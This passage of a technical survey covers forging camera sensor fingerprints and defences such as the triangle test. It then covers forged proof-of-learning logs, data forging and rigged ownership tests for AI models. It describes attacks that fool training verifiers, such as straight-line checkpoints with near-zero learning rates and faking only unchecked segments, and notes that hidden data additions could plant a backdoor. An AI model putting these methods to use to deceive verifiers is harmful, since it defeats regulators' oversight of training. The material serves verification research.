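Alice may be unable to find any of the pictures Eve used, but she has another defence if Eve plants the same estimate in more than one picture, perhaps to make the evidence more convincing. The forgeries then contain the same leftover noise. In the example, the inner product of the estimate with itself is $1 + 100/N$, exactly what a stolen picture would give. Alice runs the triangle test as before, with a second forgery in place of the candidate.

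Goljan and colleagues made 147 more forgeries for each value of $N$ and tested them against each of the original six. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the test linked 82 to 99% of the pairs when Eve had used 20 pictures, 63 to 95% when she had used 50, and 40 to 85% when she had used 100. Comparing forgeries with each other worked slightly worse than having the stolen pictures when Eve had used 20, but better when she had used 100.

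Part of the reason may be that all the forgeries started as pictures from the same camera model, and light denoising does not fully remove what such pictures share. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) mentions noise from Eve's camera as a second thing two forgeries share. Collecting more of Alice's pictures does not weaken that noise, but Eve can avoid it by using a different camera for each forgery. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) uses this method to defeat a login scheme that relied on two forged pictures sharing the pattern of the camera that actually took them. Eve could also divide Alice's pictures into separate sets and estimate a new fingerprint for each forgery. The leftover noise would then differ between forgeries,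 but each estimate would rest on fewer pictures, so any stolen picture Alice found would stand out more.

### How much harder did forgery become?

The 2010 paper concludes that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace is "significantly more difficult than previously thought". The experiments support this well when Eve has a few dozen pictures from Alice's website. Before the triangle test existed, she could expect to succeed with free software and an afternoon's work. The test lets Alice identify the pictures Eve used, which a judge can understand more easily than a disputed correlation. Fridrich's later chapter makes a slightly weaker claim, that a traceless forgery "appears rather difficult".

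The result depends heavily on whether Alice can get the stolen pictures. By the first section's formula, a match had a likelihood ratio of 108 when 1% of the unrelated pictures were forgeries and 90% of those forgeries passed the camera test. Suppose Alice always has the stolen pictures and the pooled test performs as in the hardest Nikon case, catching 95% of forgeries and wrongly rejecting 3% of genuine photographs. A match that passes both tests then has a ratio of about 2,000. If she has the stolen pictures in only half of the cases, and the test catches no forgeries in the others, the ratio is only about 200. Even a perfect test would then do little better, because it would still miss every forgery whose source pictures Alice could not find.

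Those pictures may be missing, for example because Alice deleted them or because Eve had the camera long enough to photograph a cloudy sky herself. Goljan and colleagues looked for a test that needs only the forgery and found none that worked. One idea was to show the forged picture on a monitor, photograph the monitor with Alice's camera and compare how strongly the fingerprint appeared in the two versions, but the fine detail differed too much for a fair comparison. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González suggest looking for structure in the forgery's noise that does not match its scene. This would also work without the stolen pictures, but they offer it only as a possibility.

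Even when the pictures exist, finding them takes work. Quiring and colleagues point out that Alice may have to test every picture she has ever made public, and can do so only after the forgery has appeared. That is reasonable in a criminal case, but it would be far too slow for a service that identified customers by their phone's sensor and had to run the test at every login. Customers might also object to handing over all their pictures.

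An investigator also has to trust that the candidate photographs are unaltered. If Alice took the incriminating picture, she could mix a little of its noise into an old photograph and claim that Eve had stolen it. A copy that a website had archived before the incriminating picture existed would be much better evidence than a file from Alice's computer.

The threshold must also be set carefully. Geradts (2026) released open software for the attack and a simplified version of the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, and tried both on small simulated sensors with ten stolen pictures. For each pair of candidates, the simplified test multiplies the three correlations between the forgery and the two candidates, then keeps the highest result across all pairs. A forgery scored higher than an innocent picture 99.9% of the time. But a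 conventional threshold of three standard deviations, measured on a reference group of unrelated pictures, wrongly flagged 13% of the innocent ones. Geradts attributes this partly to similarities between the simulated scenes and warns against using any of the thresholds in real cases.

A larger problem with applying this result to Alice's situation is that the innocent pictures in the simulation came from the other camera and did not carry her fingerprint. A genuine photograph from her camera would share the fingerprint with every candidate, so it would also score higher than an unrelated picture. The 99.9% therefore does not show that the simplified version can tell a forgery from a genuine photograph. The original test can because it first predicts how much correlation the shared fingerprint should cause.

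Finally, Eve tried hard to fool the camera test in the 2010 work, but she made no attempt to fool the triangle test. Once the method was public, an adaptive attacker could try to weaken the leftover noise. Caldelli, Amerini and Novi studied how she might do this in *An analysis on attacker actions in fingerprint-copy attack in source camera identification* (2011), which came out the same year as the journal article.

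## Stronger copies, new defences and doubts about uniqueness in camera forensics (2012 to 2026)

Once Goljan and colleagues had published the triangle test, Eve knew that Alice would check the forgery for noise from the stolen pictures. Eve could not simply delete this noise, because her only estimate of the fingerprint came from those pictures, but she could try to make it too faint to find.

### Diluting the leftovers

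Marra, Roli and colleagues (2014), in *Attacking the triangle test in sensor-based camera identification*, described the contest as a two-party game in which every attack calls for a new countermeasure. Their algorithm for attacking the triangle test significantly improved the attacker's success in typical scenarios.

Li and colleagues measured a related attack in 2017. Their forger splits the target picture into small blocks and estimates each block's fingerprint from a different random selection of the stolen pictures, so each stolen picture leaves noise in only some of the blocks. They used 2,900 pictures from four cameras. Alice had a Nikon D7000, and Eve had another D7000, a Canon and a Pentax. They compared this "spread" copy with the ordinary one at two strengths, which changed a typical pixel by about 0.8 and about 0.45 of a brightness step. For forgeries from Eve's Nikon, the table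 shows the share of stolen pictures that the triangle test found when testing one picture at a time.

| Pictures Eve stole | Ordinary copy, stronger | Ordinary copy, fainter | Spread copy, stronger | Spread copy, fainter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 87% | 97% | 77% |
| 100 | 92% | 64% | 54% | 12% |
| 300 | 67% | 28% | 7% | 1% |

Almost all the stronger forgeries passed the camera test, whichever method Eve used. Among the fainter forgeries, at least 97% of the ordinary copies and 93 to 94% of the spread copies passed.

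The earlier simplified example for the triangle test suggests why spreading works. The fingerprint there has energy 1 and each picture's private noise has energy 100. Suppose Eve steals 100 pictures and uses 10 for each block. Each stolen picture then contributes to only a tenth of the blocks, but its noise in those blocks is ten times as strong as if she had averaged all 100, so its total trace in the estimate is the same. Averaging 10 pictures instead of 100 also raises the energy of the leftover noise from 1 to 10, and so the energy of the whole estimate from 2 to 11. Li and colleagues compared the methods at equal visible change to the picture, which means planting the noisier estimate at $\sqrt{2/11}$, or 43%, of the strength. This reduces both the victim's fingerprint and the leftover noise to 43%, a loss that the camera test can easily tolerate but the triangle test can't.

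If this is right, much of the benefit comes from planting a fainter fingerprint, which Eve can also do with an ordinary copy. The table fits this reading. With 100 stolen pictures, making the ordinary copy fainter cut detection from 92% to 64%, and all of those forgeries still passed the camera test.

The pooled test, which combines the evidence from many candidate pictures, did better. When Eve had stolen at least 200 pictures and every candidate Alice tested was one of them, it caught over 95% of ordinary copies and up to 88% of spread ones. It did much worse when most of the candidates were innocent, catching fewer than 54% of the spread copies on average when at most 40% of the candidates were stolen. Barni and colleagues observed in 2018 that the existing attacks were much less effective against pooling. Later that year, *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification*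 (Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack that greatly reduced the pooled test's accuracy. A randomised version kept working even when the investigator adapted the test to it. The outcome depended heavily on how many pictures Alice tested compared with how many Eve had used.

### The forger's trade-off

A fainter copy is harder to trace but more likely to fail the camera test. When Eve used the Canon and 100 stolen pictures, her stronger spread copies passed the camera test 99% of the time, and the triangle test found 34% of the stolen pictures. Her fainter copies passed 80% of the time, and the triangle test found 5%. Eve therefore has reason to plant a fainter copy only if somebody might run the triangle test.

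Game theory studies choices like this, where the result also depends on what someone else chooses. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2013) applied it to the forger and the investigator in *Game theoretic analysis of camera source identification*. They pointed out that the camera test does not account for possible forgery and that forgers seldom consider the traces they leave, so measuring either side's methods alone can give misleading results. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game*, extended the analysis to games of incomplete information, in which the players do not know everything about each other. Forgers are often in that position, since Eve cannot be sure which tests Alice's expert will run or how many old pictures Alice has kept.

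The 2017 work also offered a test that does not need any of the stolen pictures, something Goljan and colleagues had sought without success. The test uses the noise level of the questioned picture.

### Other evidence in the forged picture

The camera that really took a forged picture can also give it away.

Bruno, Cattaneo and Capasso (2020), in *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks*, photographed a test chart with 20 Nikon cameras of the same model, filtered the pictures to try to remove each camera's own fingerprint, and planted the other cameras' fingerprints in them. Of 22,800 doctored pictures, 92% matched the planted camera best. In almost every pairing, though, the second-best match was the camera that had taken the picture, so the filtering had not removed its fingerprint. An investigator who suspects Eve and can get her camera could therefore look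 for its fingerprint in the forgery. This would not work in the case Goljan and colleagues assumed, where she has destroyed the camera and never published a picture from it.

The same experiment also showed that forgery takes care. When the researchers used four phones of different models, they had to crop or resize the fingerprints to fit, and only about 5% of the transfers worked.

Scene remnants are a second kind of evidence. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González, who had shown that an estimated fingerprint can reveal the content of the pictures it was made from, planted one such estimate in an unrelated photograph. The outline of a car from one of the source pictures was plainly visible in the noise residual of the forgery's sky, and remained visible after they had compressed all the pictures as JPEG files. Such a remnant gives an investigator good reason to suspect a copy.

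They also built a test of whether a picture had been used to estimate a camera's fingerprint. With a Nikon D7000, it could pick out the 50 pictures they had used from a set of 190, but with a Canon 600D it failed systematically, for reasons they could not fully explain. The test is a privacy risk as well as a defence, because a criminal who obtained a police fingerprint file could use it to work out which pictures the police had, and so perhaps who had supplied them.

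Eve can respond to this too. One privacy measure the researchers discuss evens out the strength of the estimate from place to place, which hides much of the scene and barely affects camera identification. They note that such measures would also make a copy harder to detect.

### A part of the fingerprint that Alice never published

In 2015, Quiring and Kirchner proposed a different kind of defence, in which Alice keeps part of her fingerprint from Eve. It relies on JPEG compression, which divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each square as 64 numbers, one for each of 64 patterns that range from even brightness to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a step size, which is generally larger for finer patterns. If the step is 40, a value of 12 becomes 0. The PRNU is faint and spreads almost evenly across all 64 patterns, so compression destroys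 most of its finest detail.

Alice publishes only JPEG files and keeps her uncompressed pictures private. Her estimate of the fingerprint then includes fine detail that Eve's lacks. If someone attributes an uncompressed picture to Alice, the examiner compares only the fine detail. Quiring and Kirchner called this part of the pattern a fragile fingerprint.

In 2019 Quiring and colleagues tried to break the scheme. They gave the forger 4,648 public pictures from a Nikon D7000 and planted the fingerprint estimated from them in 100 uncompressed pictures from another camera. The attack succeeded when the public pictures had JPEG quality 100, the highest setting. At quality 90, the forger had to plant the fingerprint extremely strongly to pass the stricter versions of the test. At quality 85, no strength worked against a test that used only the 15 finest patterns, and collecting more pictures improved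 the forger's estimate only slowly.

They also tried to reconstruct the lost detail by choosing the values that made neighbouring pixels as similar as possible. This gave the forger a worse estimate of the fragile fingerprint than using the compressed pictures directly. They used a standard optimisation method, so a neural network trained on the task might still do better.

The scheme works well alongside the triangle test. In a trial with 150 stolen pictures at quality 90, the forger could pass a lenient version of the fragile test only by planting the fingerprint strongly. At that strength, the triangle test already identified more than half of the stolen pictures.

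Its main weakness is that it protects only uncompressed pictures. A forger can avoid the test by presenting the forgery as an ordinary JPEG, because a genuine JPEG would also lack the fine detail. Alice must also have been careful from the start about the quality of the pictures she shared. Quiring and colleagues collected 1.4 million pictures from five websites and found an average JPEG quality of 83.5, with a standard deviation of 9.2. If the values follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the pictures are above 90, where the protection becomes doubtful.

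### Copies made by neural networks

All of these forgers estimated the fingerprint with a formula. *SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2021) instead trains two neural networks that improve by competing with each other. One adds camera traces to a computer-generated picture, and the other tries to tell the result from a real photograph. The forger needs sample pictures from the target camera but no knowledge of the detectors. The altered pictures fooled both programs that identify camera models and programs that spot generated pictures.

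SpoC copies the traces shared by cameras of one model, such as those left by their processing software. It does not copy the PRNU of an individual sensor, so it could make a picture look as if it came from Alice's camera model but not from her own camera. Geradts argues that learned transfer weakens the statistical link on which the triangle test depends, and that the most valuable next step is a detector for such transfer that a court could understand. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how these networks work, not on measurements of how well the triangle test performs against them.

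Geradts also cites a 2025 work, *Spoofing camera source attribution via PRNU transfer attacks on physical and AI-generated images*, as extending fingerprint transfer to AI-generated pictures. Because no camera took them, these pictures have no original sensor pattern for an investigator to find beneath the planted one. They may still contain the characteristic noise that image generators leave, which can link a picture to its source. *Boon or Bane* (2026) examines whether this noise and the noise in modern phone pictures interfere with each other.

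### Modern cameras that match each other

Phones raise a problem unrelated to forgery. Modern phones merge several exposures, blur backgrounds artificially and sharpen detail, and phones of the same model do this in the same way. If this processing leaves its own pattern in the images, two phones of the same model can appear to share a fingerprint.

For *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva collected over 33,000 Flickr pictures taken by 372 phones and 114 cameras of 70 recent models. They compared each fingerprint with pictures from other devices of the same model, at the usual PCE threshold of 60. Many models had few or no false matches, but the false match rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at its 12-megapixel setting, 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro and 99.2% for the Fujifilm X-T30.

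The large test of 2009 had found 2.4 false matches in 100,000. The two studies are not quite comparable, because the earlier one mixed 150 models, and some of the new rates rest on very few devices, only two for the P20 Pro. Even so, the gap is far too large for these limitations to explain. The Fujifilm cameras record their serial numbers in the picture files, so Iuliani and colleagues could confirm that they were different cameras. For several phones, location data suggested that the owners were far apart.

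At a false match rate of 18.1%, a match is at most 5.5 times as likely when the suspect's phone took the picture as when another Galaxy S10 did. If 1% of unrelated pictures are forged and 90% of those forgeries succeed, as assumed earlier, this maximum falls only to 5.3. For such a phone, accidental matches are a much bigger problem than forged ones.

Raising the threshold enough to exclude the false matches would also exclude most true ones, because pictures from the wrong device often scored well above the median for pictures from the right one. The researchers found no single cause. Most of the iPhone's false matches came from portrait mode, which blurs the background. On the Huawei Mate 20 Pro, false matches appeared at 10 and 20 megapixels but not at 40, possibly because of the way the phone combines neighbouring pixels. The Samsung false matches had no evident explanation.

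### Finding the shared patterns

Later researchers have traced some of these patterns. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, studied the Leica Q2, which had a false match rate of 38%. Five of the seven sources of Leica pictures they examined produced false matches, and all five had traces of Adobe software deep in their metadata. They processed a blank image in Adobe Lightroom and found a faint pattern, 128 pixels square, repeated across the result. Adobe staff told them that the program adds it deliberately to prevent visible bands in areas of smooth colour. After the researchers removed the pattern from the fingerprint estimates, the false matches disappeared.

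The Leica sensors were therefore distinguishable all along. Iuliani and colleagues had tried to exclude edited pictures by checking the software named in each file against a list of over 90 programs, but they missed some. An examiner could easily miss edited pictures too.

*Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports that several Galaxy S and A phones add diagonal patterns to their images, causing false matches, and finds that working from raw images prevents them. This helps only when the examiner has raw files, which most people never save.

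Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, looked for a correction that does not require finding the cause first. They score the questioned picture against the suspect's phone as usual, then subtract its average score against other phones of the same model and software version:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{PCE}_{\text{suspect}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{PCE}_i$$

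Here $K$ is the number of other phones, and the PCE is negative when the correlation is negative. Suppose a picture scores 1,600 against the phone that took it and 1,500 against each of three others. A threshold of 60 accepts all four phones. After the subtraction, the right phone scores 100 and each wrong one scores 1,500 − 1,533, or −33.

The researchers tried this on 1,200 pictures from 30 recent phones. The table gives the share of true matches found with each score when the threshold allowed 5% false matches.

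| Phones | Usual score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, largest group | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The iPhone results are good evidence that each sensor's own pattern survives underneath the shared one, but the gains for the Samsung and Google phones are much smaller. Loison and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not ready for casework. A false match rate of 5% is far too high, and no group had more than six phones. The score also depends on the phone that took the picture being among the candidates. In the example, a wrong phone gets a negative score because the right phone raises the average it is compared with. If the right phone is missing, the wrong ones score about zero, which is closer to the score of a true match.

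### Thresholds for calling a picture forged

A test for forgery also needs a suitable comparison group. Over the simulation's 100 trials, Geradts tuned each forgery to reach a PCE of exactly 60. The average image quality was 59.2 decibels, which corresponds to changing a typical pixel by less than a third of a brightness step. A cut-off of three standard deviations above the reference group caught every forgery, the lowest of which scored 8.8, but it also flagged 13% of the innocent pictures, the highest of which scored 16.1.

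A cut-off of 10.2 reduced the false alarms to 1% and still caught 99% of the forgeries. But that 1% was one of only 100 innocent pictures, so the true rate could be several times higher. The simulated sensors were only 128 pixels square, and their pixel differences of about 3% were several times stronger than in Fridrich's example of a real camera. None of the innocent pictures came from the framed camera, so the 300 genuine photographs that Barni and colleagues tested are a better guide to how often the test would wrongly help a guilty photographer.

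The simulation used the original attack, and Geradts deliberately left out refinements designed to evade the triangle test. The figures therefore give little information about a forger who uses the methods of 2017 or 2018.

### Six questions for any fingerprint

The history of camera fingerprints suggests six questions to ask before relying on any fingerprint that somebody might want to forge, including a model's.

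1. Who can see enough to estimate the fingerprint? Posting a few dozen pictures was enough to expose a camera's.

2. Does a copy carry leftovers of its making? If it does, the defender has something to look for. It matters whether finding them requires the material the forger used, because that may be lost or hard to identify.

3. Does detection fail as the attacker's data grow? A detection rate measured against 20 stolen pictures says little about a forger with 300, so a useful study varies the amount.

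4. Does the verifier hold something the forger never saw? Alice's uncompressed pictures qualify only if she kept them private from the beginning. A secret also helps only with the kinds of evidence it covers.

5. Was the threshold set on a suitable population? The innocent examples should be the ones most likely to cause confusion, such as phones of the same model when testing for a match, or genuine pictures from the framed camera when testing for a forgery.

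6. Was the test tried against an adaptive attacker? The triangle test did well against forgers who had never heard of it and much worse against those who had. Until somebody has made a serious attempt to defeat a test, its published detection rate is best read as an upper limit.

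## Forged training records and false claims of model ownership (2021 to 2025)

With AI models, the forger may be the party presenting the evidence, whereas a camera forger alters a picture and leaves someone else to examine it. Without changing any weights, a developer can give a regulator an invented account of how it trained a model, and an accuser can give a judge a fingerprint test it designed to match other people's models.

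### Keeping a log of training

Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps. At each step, the developer's program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's average error on them (the loss, $L$) and calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_t)$$

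The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers keep a log of training to prove that they did the work. Every $k$ steps, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights. The log also lists the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so a thief cannot copy it and claim to have had it first. The log was originally meant to settle ownership disputes and to check work that a developer had outsourced to other people's computers. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that a regulator could use it to check how a developer had trained a model.

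The verifier repeats only part of the training. It first tests whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution that the developer named. If training started from an existing model, the developer has to supply that model's log too. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky starting point. For each epoch, the verifier then finds the $Q$ largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the $k$ steps behind each one and accepts the result if

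$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

where $W'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, $W_{t+k}$ is the checkpoint in the log, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest steps tend to be small, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves a big jump.

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for slight differences between honest reruns. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics chips (GPUs) often change the order to save time.

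Even partial checking takes a lot of computation. With a training set of 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, each epoch has 391 steps. Rerunning five stretches of ten steps in each epoch repeats about 13% of the training. Over 200 epochs, those stretches would include practically every picture in the training set, and the developer would have to show them all to the verifier.

The scheme works only if forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. Jia and colleagues assumed that a thief has the final weights, and even the training data, but doesn't know the random choices used in training. By their analysis, recovering the earlier weights by running gradient descent backwards takes at least as much computation as training. But a thief can use any history that passes the verifier's checks, even if it isn't the real one.

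### Logs of training that never happened

Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and colleagues published the first attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). In the version that worked, the thief fabricated a series of checkpoints from a starting point to the stolen model, then altered training examples until they produced almost no gradient. When a verifier reran a step, the weights would hardly change, so they would still be close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

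Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack relied on generous settings. On one image dataset, it worked with checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they cut both to about a tenth of those values. The verifier chooses these settings, so it could have blocked the attack by making them stricter.

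The group, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, later broke the scheme more thoroughly. In its "infinitesimal update" attack, the thief again places checkpoints along a straight line, but declares a learning rate close to zero and can fill the log with random examples.

The distances involved show how easy this is. When Fang and her co-workers trained a small image network twice, changing only the random choices, the final weights differed by about 71 units. Their tolerance was 0.8% of such a distance, or about 0.57. Suppose the thief starts 70 units from the stolen model and must log a checkpoint every ten steps for 200 epochs of 391 steps each. That makes about 7,800 gaps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are about 0.009 units apart. When the verifier reruns ten steps at a learning rate near zero, the weights barely move, so the result is about 0.009 units from the next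 checkpoint, or about a sixtieth of the tolerance. The thief has done no training, but rerunning every step in the log would not reveal this.

A verifier might find the learning rate suspicious, but honest developers also lower it during a run, so the verifier would need a rule for how low is too low. Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step. Writing $g$ for the change in the log and $g'$ for the change the verifier gets, the verifier accepts only if

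$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

In the example, $g$ has length 0.009 and $g'$ has a length of almost zero. Their difference has a length of about 0.009, far more than the shorter of the two, so the forgery fails. The rule also catches steps in the wrong direction, because $g$, $g'$ and their difference form a triangle, and when the difference is the shortest side, the angle between $g$ and $g'$ is less than 60 degrees. In the group's experiments, this rule stopped the known attacks on the tolerance.

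It cannot help with steps that nobody reruns, and a second attack exploits this. In each epoch, the thief does five stretches of real training at a high learning rate, which produce five large, valid changes to the weights, and fills the rest with small invented changes. A verifier who checks only the five largest changes finds nothing wrong. The attack requires knowing that the verifier will check five, but with that knowledge it succeeded every time in the experiments. In the example above, it would take about 13% as much computation as real training.

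Adding random checks would quickly expose this thief, because most of the log is false. The checks are much less useful against a developer who falsifies only a small part of a log. If 1% of the segments are false, 50 random checks miss all of them about 60% of the time, and 1% of a long run may be enough to hide training on forbidden data.

### Why nobody can prove that a log is genuine

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of the scheme without understanding training better. One obstacle is the noise in honest reruns. They proved that for any chosen share of honest steps, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts that share, but finding it requires a model of how noise varies with the chip, the software and the stage of training, and no such model exists. Another obstacle is that nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps whose validity would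 guarantee the rest.

The hardest problem is that a thief might use the final weights to find a sequence of valid training steps that reaches them with little computation. The verifier could not rule this out even by rerunning every step with a perfect tolerance. This is easy to do for simple models, because their loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training leads there from any start. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and whether knowing one of them reduces the computation needed to reach it is an open question in learning theory.

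The evidence so far favours the honest developer. In the experiments, independent training runs ended 71 units apart, while the weights were only 55 units from zero, so a thief is very unlikely to arrive at the stolen model by accident. The group also tried to steer training towards a stolen model, by reordering the data and by combining steps in whatever proportions brought the weights closest. The best method kept reducing the distance but was still far from the target after using as much computation as honest training. Proof-of-learning rests on unproven assumptions, as cryptography does, but it was only a year old, while researchers have attacked cryptography's main assumptions for decades.

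### Tying the log to the data

A developer that lies to a regulator is harder to stop than a thief. It has every checkpoint because it did train the model, and it may be willing to use more computation on the lie than on the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), where the developer must show exactly which data produced the model. They called a solution a proof-of-training-data.

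Their protocol makes the developer choose its data before training begins. The developer hashes every example $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the hashes together with a 32-bit number $r$ of its own choice, and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big)$$

The number $s$ seeds public random-number generators, which set the starting weights, the order of the training data and the examples held out for testing. If the developer later changes a single character of one example, the starting weights and the data order change completely.

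This also defeats crafted examples. To make an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be at that moment, but they depend on the seed, which depends on the example.

The verifier still has to check that the developer really used this data in this order. Choi and colleagues found a cheap way to do so. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. They measured it as

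$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - L(d, W)$$

and looked at how much it rose between one checkpoint and the next. For examples from the segment between those checkpoints, the rise should usually be above the median for the whole training set. If the developer has lied about the order, about half of them will be. Suppose the verifier samples 80 examples from a segment and 60 of them are above the median. With the wrong order, that would happen by chance about 4 times in a million.

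A similar comparison can show that the developer skipped some of the data. The verifier finds the value below which 10% of the held-out examples fall. About 10% of the examples the developer skipped should also fall below that value, along with a much smaller share of the examples it used. If 4% of a segment's supposed training examples fall below that value, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

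These tests require the verifier to calculate losses, which takes about a third as much compute as training on the same examples. The protocol uses four such calculations, each on 1% of the data, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. The verifier can therefore test every segment and rerun training only for suspicious segments and a few chosen at random.

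For the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

| What the developer does | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs and reports them as one | A jump in the weights, and no lingering advantage on data from before the join |
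| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No advantage on the data supposedly used between them |
| Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | More examples below the line than in an honest segment |
| Secretly adds 50% more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind | Normal results on the loss tests, but an unusually large change in the weights |

Secret additions are the hardest to detect, because the verifier cannot test examples it has never seen. A developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection, so the protocol cannot rule out a planted backdoor or the use of one copyrighted book. A developer might also hide a large change in the weights by using a lower learning rate than it reports, a possibility the researchers left for later work.

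The protocol also requires the verifier to have access to the data, weights and code, which developers guard closely. The data must exist before training, which rules out reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for leading language models, so the protocol could cover only part of their training.

The protocol stopped every attack published against proof-of-learning by then, but the researchers presented it as an initial proposal and did not claim it was provably secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries as something nobody had built.

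### How closely a forged batch can imitate a real one

A developer can also keep its real checkpoints and lie only about which batches of data it used between them. Thudi and colleagues introduced this form of data forging in 2022. Suppose a woman proves that a company trained a model on her photograph. The company could produce a log that replaces her photograph with another that yields almost the same gradient. It could then deny having used her photograph, or claim to have deleted it from the model.

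In the early attacks, the developer draws many random batches from the rest of its data and keeps the one whose gradient is closest to that of the original batch. The attacks' inventors argued that the remaining error would look like ordinary hardware noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by measuring both the error and the noise.

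They trained LeNet, a network with about 62,000 weights, on handwritten digits, and VGGmini, with about 5.75 million, on small colour photographs. They saved a checkpoint after every step and reran each step honestly. The result usually differed from the checkpoint by about $10^{-8}$ on the chip used for training. The largest difference, about $10^{-6}$, was between two different chips. To pass as noise, a forged batch would have to produce an error no larger than that. The table shows the smallest errors the forgeries achieved with batches of 1,000 examples.

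| Network and stage of training | One example replaced | All 1,000 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, early | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| LeNet, late | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-1}$ |
| VGGmini, early | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| VGGmini, late | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-1}$ |

Most of the forgeries had errors at least 100 times too large. One case came close enough, but the attack was unreliable there, and its errors ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ depending on the batch. Success in that case would still not be enough, because LeNet saw every example about 20 times. A developer hiding one digit image would also have to forge the early batches that contained it, where the attack failed.

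Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can produce exactly the same gradient. They can if the examples may contain any numbers. Take a very simple model with weights $w$ that sorts examples into two classes. Example $x_i$ contributes $e_i x_i$ to the gradient, where $e_i$ is the model's error on it and depends only on $w \cdot x_i$. Pick any $v$ at right angles to $w$. Replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 + v$ and $x_2$ with $x_2 - (e_1/e_2)v$ leaves both errors unchanged, and the total is the same too:

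$$e_1(x_1 + v) + e_2\left(x_2 - \frac{e_1}{e_2}v\right) = e_1 x_1 + e_2 x_2$$

But real pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and very few choices of $v$ produce such values in both pictures. The researchers conjecture that finding a valid pair may be computationally infeasible even for models this simple.

These results help verifiers if they can set a tight tolerance. But a verifier that measured an error of $10^{-8}$ on its own chip and used that as the limit would reject an honest developer who had trained on another chip. Some researchers want no tolerance at all. This is possible if the verifier has the original chip, software and random seeds, and turns off the feature that reorders calculations. Under those conditions, the error in the experiments was exactly zero.

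A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would also defeat the straight-line forgery described earlier. Crossing 70 units in steps that small would take 70 million checkpoints, but the imagined run had only about 78,000 steps. The noise in that network may differ from LeNet's, but a tolerance several hundred times larger would still rule out the forgery.

Such a tight limit requires a checkpoint after every step. For GPT-2, 18,000 checkpoints at four bytes per weight would need about 9 terabytes, which is manageable. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the same number would need 36,000 terabytes. Developers of large models save checkpoints much less often, and small errors build up between them, so the verifier has to allow a larger tolerance. Tests on LeNet cannot show how much that larger tolerance would help a forger.

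### Accusations prepared in advance

The accuser in an ownership dispute may be the one who cheats. Liu and Zhang described a general procedure that covers most published ownership tests. The accuser has a set of trigger inputs and its own model's answers to them. A judge sends the inputs to the suspect's model and counts the matching answers. If the share of matches is above a threshold, and the accuser committed to its model and triggers before the suspect committed to its own, the judge rules that the suspect's model is a copy.

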